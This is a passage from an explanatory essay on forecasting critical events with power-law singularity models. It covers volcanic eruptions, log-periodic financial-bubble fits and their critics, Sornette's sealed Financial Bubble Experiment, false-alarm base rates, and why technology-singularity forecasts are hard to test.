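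A simpler method has had one success and at least one failure there. Researchers used the steady rise of the sea floor between eruptions to forecast the 2015 eruption about seven months ahead, within a one-year window. This method relies on the volcano's past behavior and does not assume a singularity. Later forecasts were unreliable because the rate of uplift kept changing. Newsbeast's *Το γιγαντιαίο υποθαλάσσιο ηφαίστειο που είναι ενεργό και αναμένεται να εκραγεί* reported that an eruption expected by late 2025 had not happened, and that the expected date had moved to mid or late 2026.

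### Bubbles and crashes

Financial physicists fit the logarithm of a share price with the same power law plus waves that Lei and Sornette use for landslides. The exponent m is between 0 and 1, so the price is finite at t_c but its growth rate is infinite. The proposed mechanism is that as more traders copy one another, a crash becomes more likely, and investors stay only if prices rise fast enough to compensate for the growing risk. In this model t_c is the most probable time for a crash, but the crash may come earlier, or the bubble may end without one. One bubble that ends without a crash therefore doesn't refute the model, and only a long record of forecasts can test it.

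Fitting all seven parameters at once is difficult because the sum of squares has many separate minima. Splitting the cosine into a sine and a cosine of fixed phase makes the formula linear in four parameters. A regression finds those four, leaving only t_c, m and ω (which sets the spacing of the waves) to search over. Analysts then discard fits with parameters outside an accepted range. This range is partly a matter of judgement, and Lei and Sornette accept values of ω from 3 to 15 for landslides, while the range in the Axial experiment is 2.5 to 25.

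The modified profile likelihood of Filimonov and colleagues gives an interval for t_c that allows for uncertainty in the other six parameters. The Axial experiment uses it alongside two other methods. The interval has the stated chance of containing the end of the bubble only if the price follows the formula, so it can't replace a record of past forecasts.

The early evidence for the model came from crashes that had already happened. Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit (1999), in *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance*, reported log-periodic waves before eight crashes between 1929 and 1998. They knew of no major crash in the previous two decades that had followed a long bubble without such waves. But an investor needs to know how often a crash follows the waves, which this evidence doesn't measure.

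Because crashes are rare, the pattern can precede most crashes and still be a false alarm most of the time. Suppose that it appears before 90 per cent of crashes and in 10 per cent of other half-years, and that a crash occurs in one half-year out of 50. In 1,000 half-years, the pattern would precede 18 of the 20 crashes but also give 98 false alarms, so only about 16 per cent of the alarms would be right.

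Critics have also questioned the pattern itself. In 2001 the economist James Feigenbaum studied the S&P 500 index before the crash of October 1987 and found that the waves were not statistically significant without the last year of data. Sornette and Johansen replied in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* that it was naive to study a critical point after removing the data closest to it. The last year does contain most of the information about the shape of the curve, but Feigenbaum's result means that the waves could not have given a reliable warning a year ahead.

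Brée and Joseph independently tested the formula on a longer history of one market in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010, published in a journal in 2013). They fitted it to Hong Kong's Hang Seng index before each of 11 crashes between 1970 and 2008. Only seven of the fits had parameters within the ranges that Johansen and Sornette had specified. The formula could have predicted the large fall during the global financial crisis, but Brée and Joseph rejected the proposed mechanism and thought the data only partly supported the fits.

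Brée, Damien Challet and Pier Paolo Peirano also studied how hard it is to estimate t_c. They found that the quality of the fit depends strongly on some combinations of parameters and hardly at all on others, including t_c. The same kind of ridge links the date and the exponent in a plain power law. They concluded that published intervals for the end of a bubble were probably too narrow.

### The Financial Bubble Experiment

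Sornette's group had already tried sealed forecasts on markets. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009) tested whether the group could recognise bubbles before they ended, and whether it could predict when they would end "with a reliability better than chance (which remains to be quantified)". The group released the digital fingerprints of three forecasts on 2 November 2009 and added a fourth in December. The second round, *The Financial Bubble Experiment, Volume II* (2010), identified seven bubbles and gave likely end dates for four. The third, *The Financial Bubble Experiment, Volume III* (2010), identified 27 and gave dates for 25. The group promised to report failures as well as successes.

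The experiment removed the worst problem with the earlier evidence, which was that researchers had picked their cases after seeing the crashes. It is still hard to estimate how often forecasts would succeed by chance, because stock markets often fall and a wide enough window will contain some kind of peak. A fair comparison would use random windows of the same length from markets that had risen just as fast, and apply the same definition of an ending to the random windows and the forecast ones.

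The number of forecasts matters too. Suppose random windows would catch the end of a bubble 30 per cent of the time. With four forecasts, three or more would succeed by luck about 8 per cent of the time, so all four would have to succeed to pass the usual 5 per cent test. With 25 independent forecasts, 12 successes would be enough. But markets tend to fall together, so one bad month could end a dozen bubbles at once, and a third round with 25 dated forecasts may contain only a few independent tests.

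### What technology data lack

Repeated events let researchers check a method in ways that a single series doesn't. With dozens of landslides, they can find out which exponents are typical and whether intervals meant to contain the date of the landslide 90 per cent of the time actually do. World population, world output and computing power are overlapping records of one history. Even if they agree, researchers still have no second history, in which the transition has already happened, to test the method on.

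Villagers and seismometers also record a landslide whether or not anyone has fitted a power law to the data, so a forecast of its date can be shown to be wrong. For technology, nobody has settled which event would count as the singularity, so a forecaster can always point to some invention near the predicted date.

The measurements are also better. The radar at Veslemannen was accurate to half a millimetre, and the slope moved several metres in its last three months. Population estimates for the year 1 are uncertain by 75 per cent. AI benchmarks are more precise than those estimates, but their tasks change within a few years, whereas the slope's movement was measured in the same unit throughout.

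Geologists can also test the mechanism separately, in repeatable laboratory experiments that load rock samples until they break. The corresponding feedback in technology is plausible, but nobody can repeat it under controlled conditions. When the link between population and its growth rate reversed in the twentieth century, demographers had no earlier cases showing how such links end.

Records of accelerations that led to nothing are just as valuable, because without them we can't estimate how many alarms are false. Veslemannen had 15 false alarms and one true one, which gives at least a rough false-alarm rate for that slope. Technology forecasts have produced several missed dates but no confirmed singularity.

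The earthquake example shows roughly how much difference repeated events make. Its calculation depends only on proportions, so its days can be read as years. With a ninety-year record of 46 countable events and ten years left, the standard error in t_c is about 21 years if the exponent must be estimated from the same record, but six years if earlier cases have already established it.
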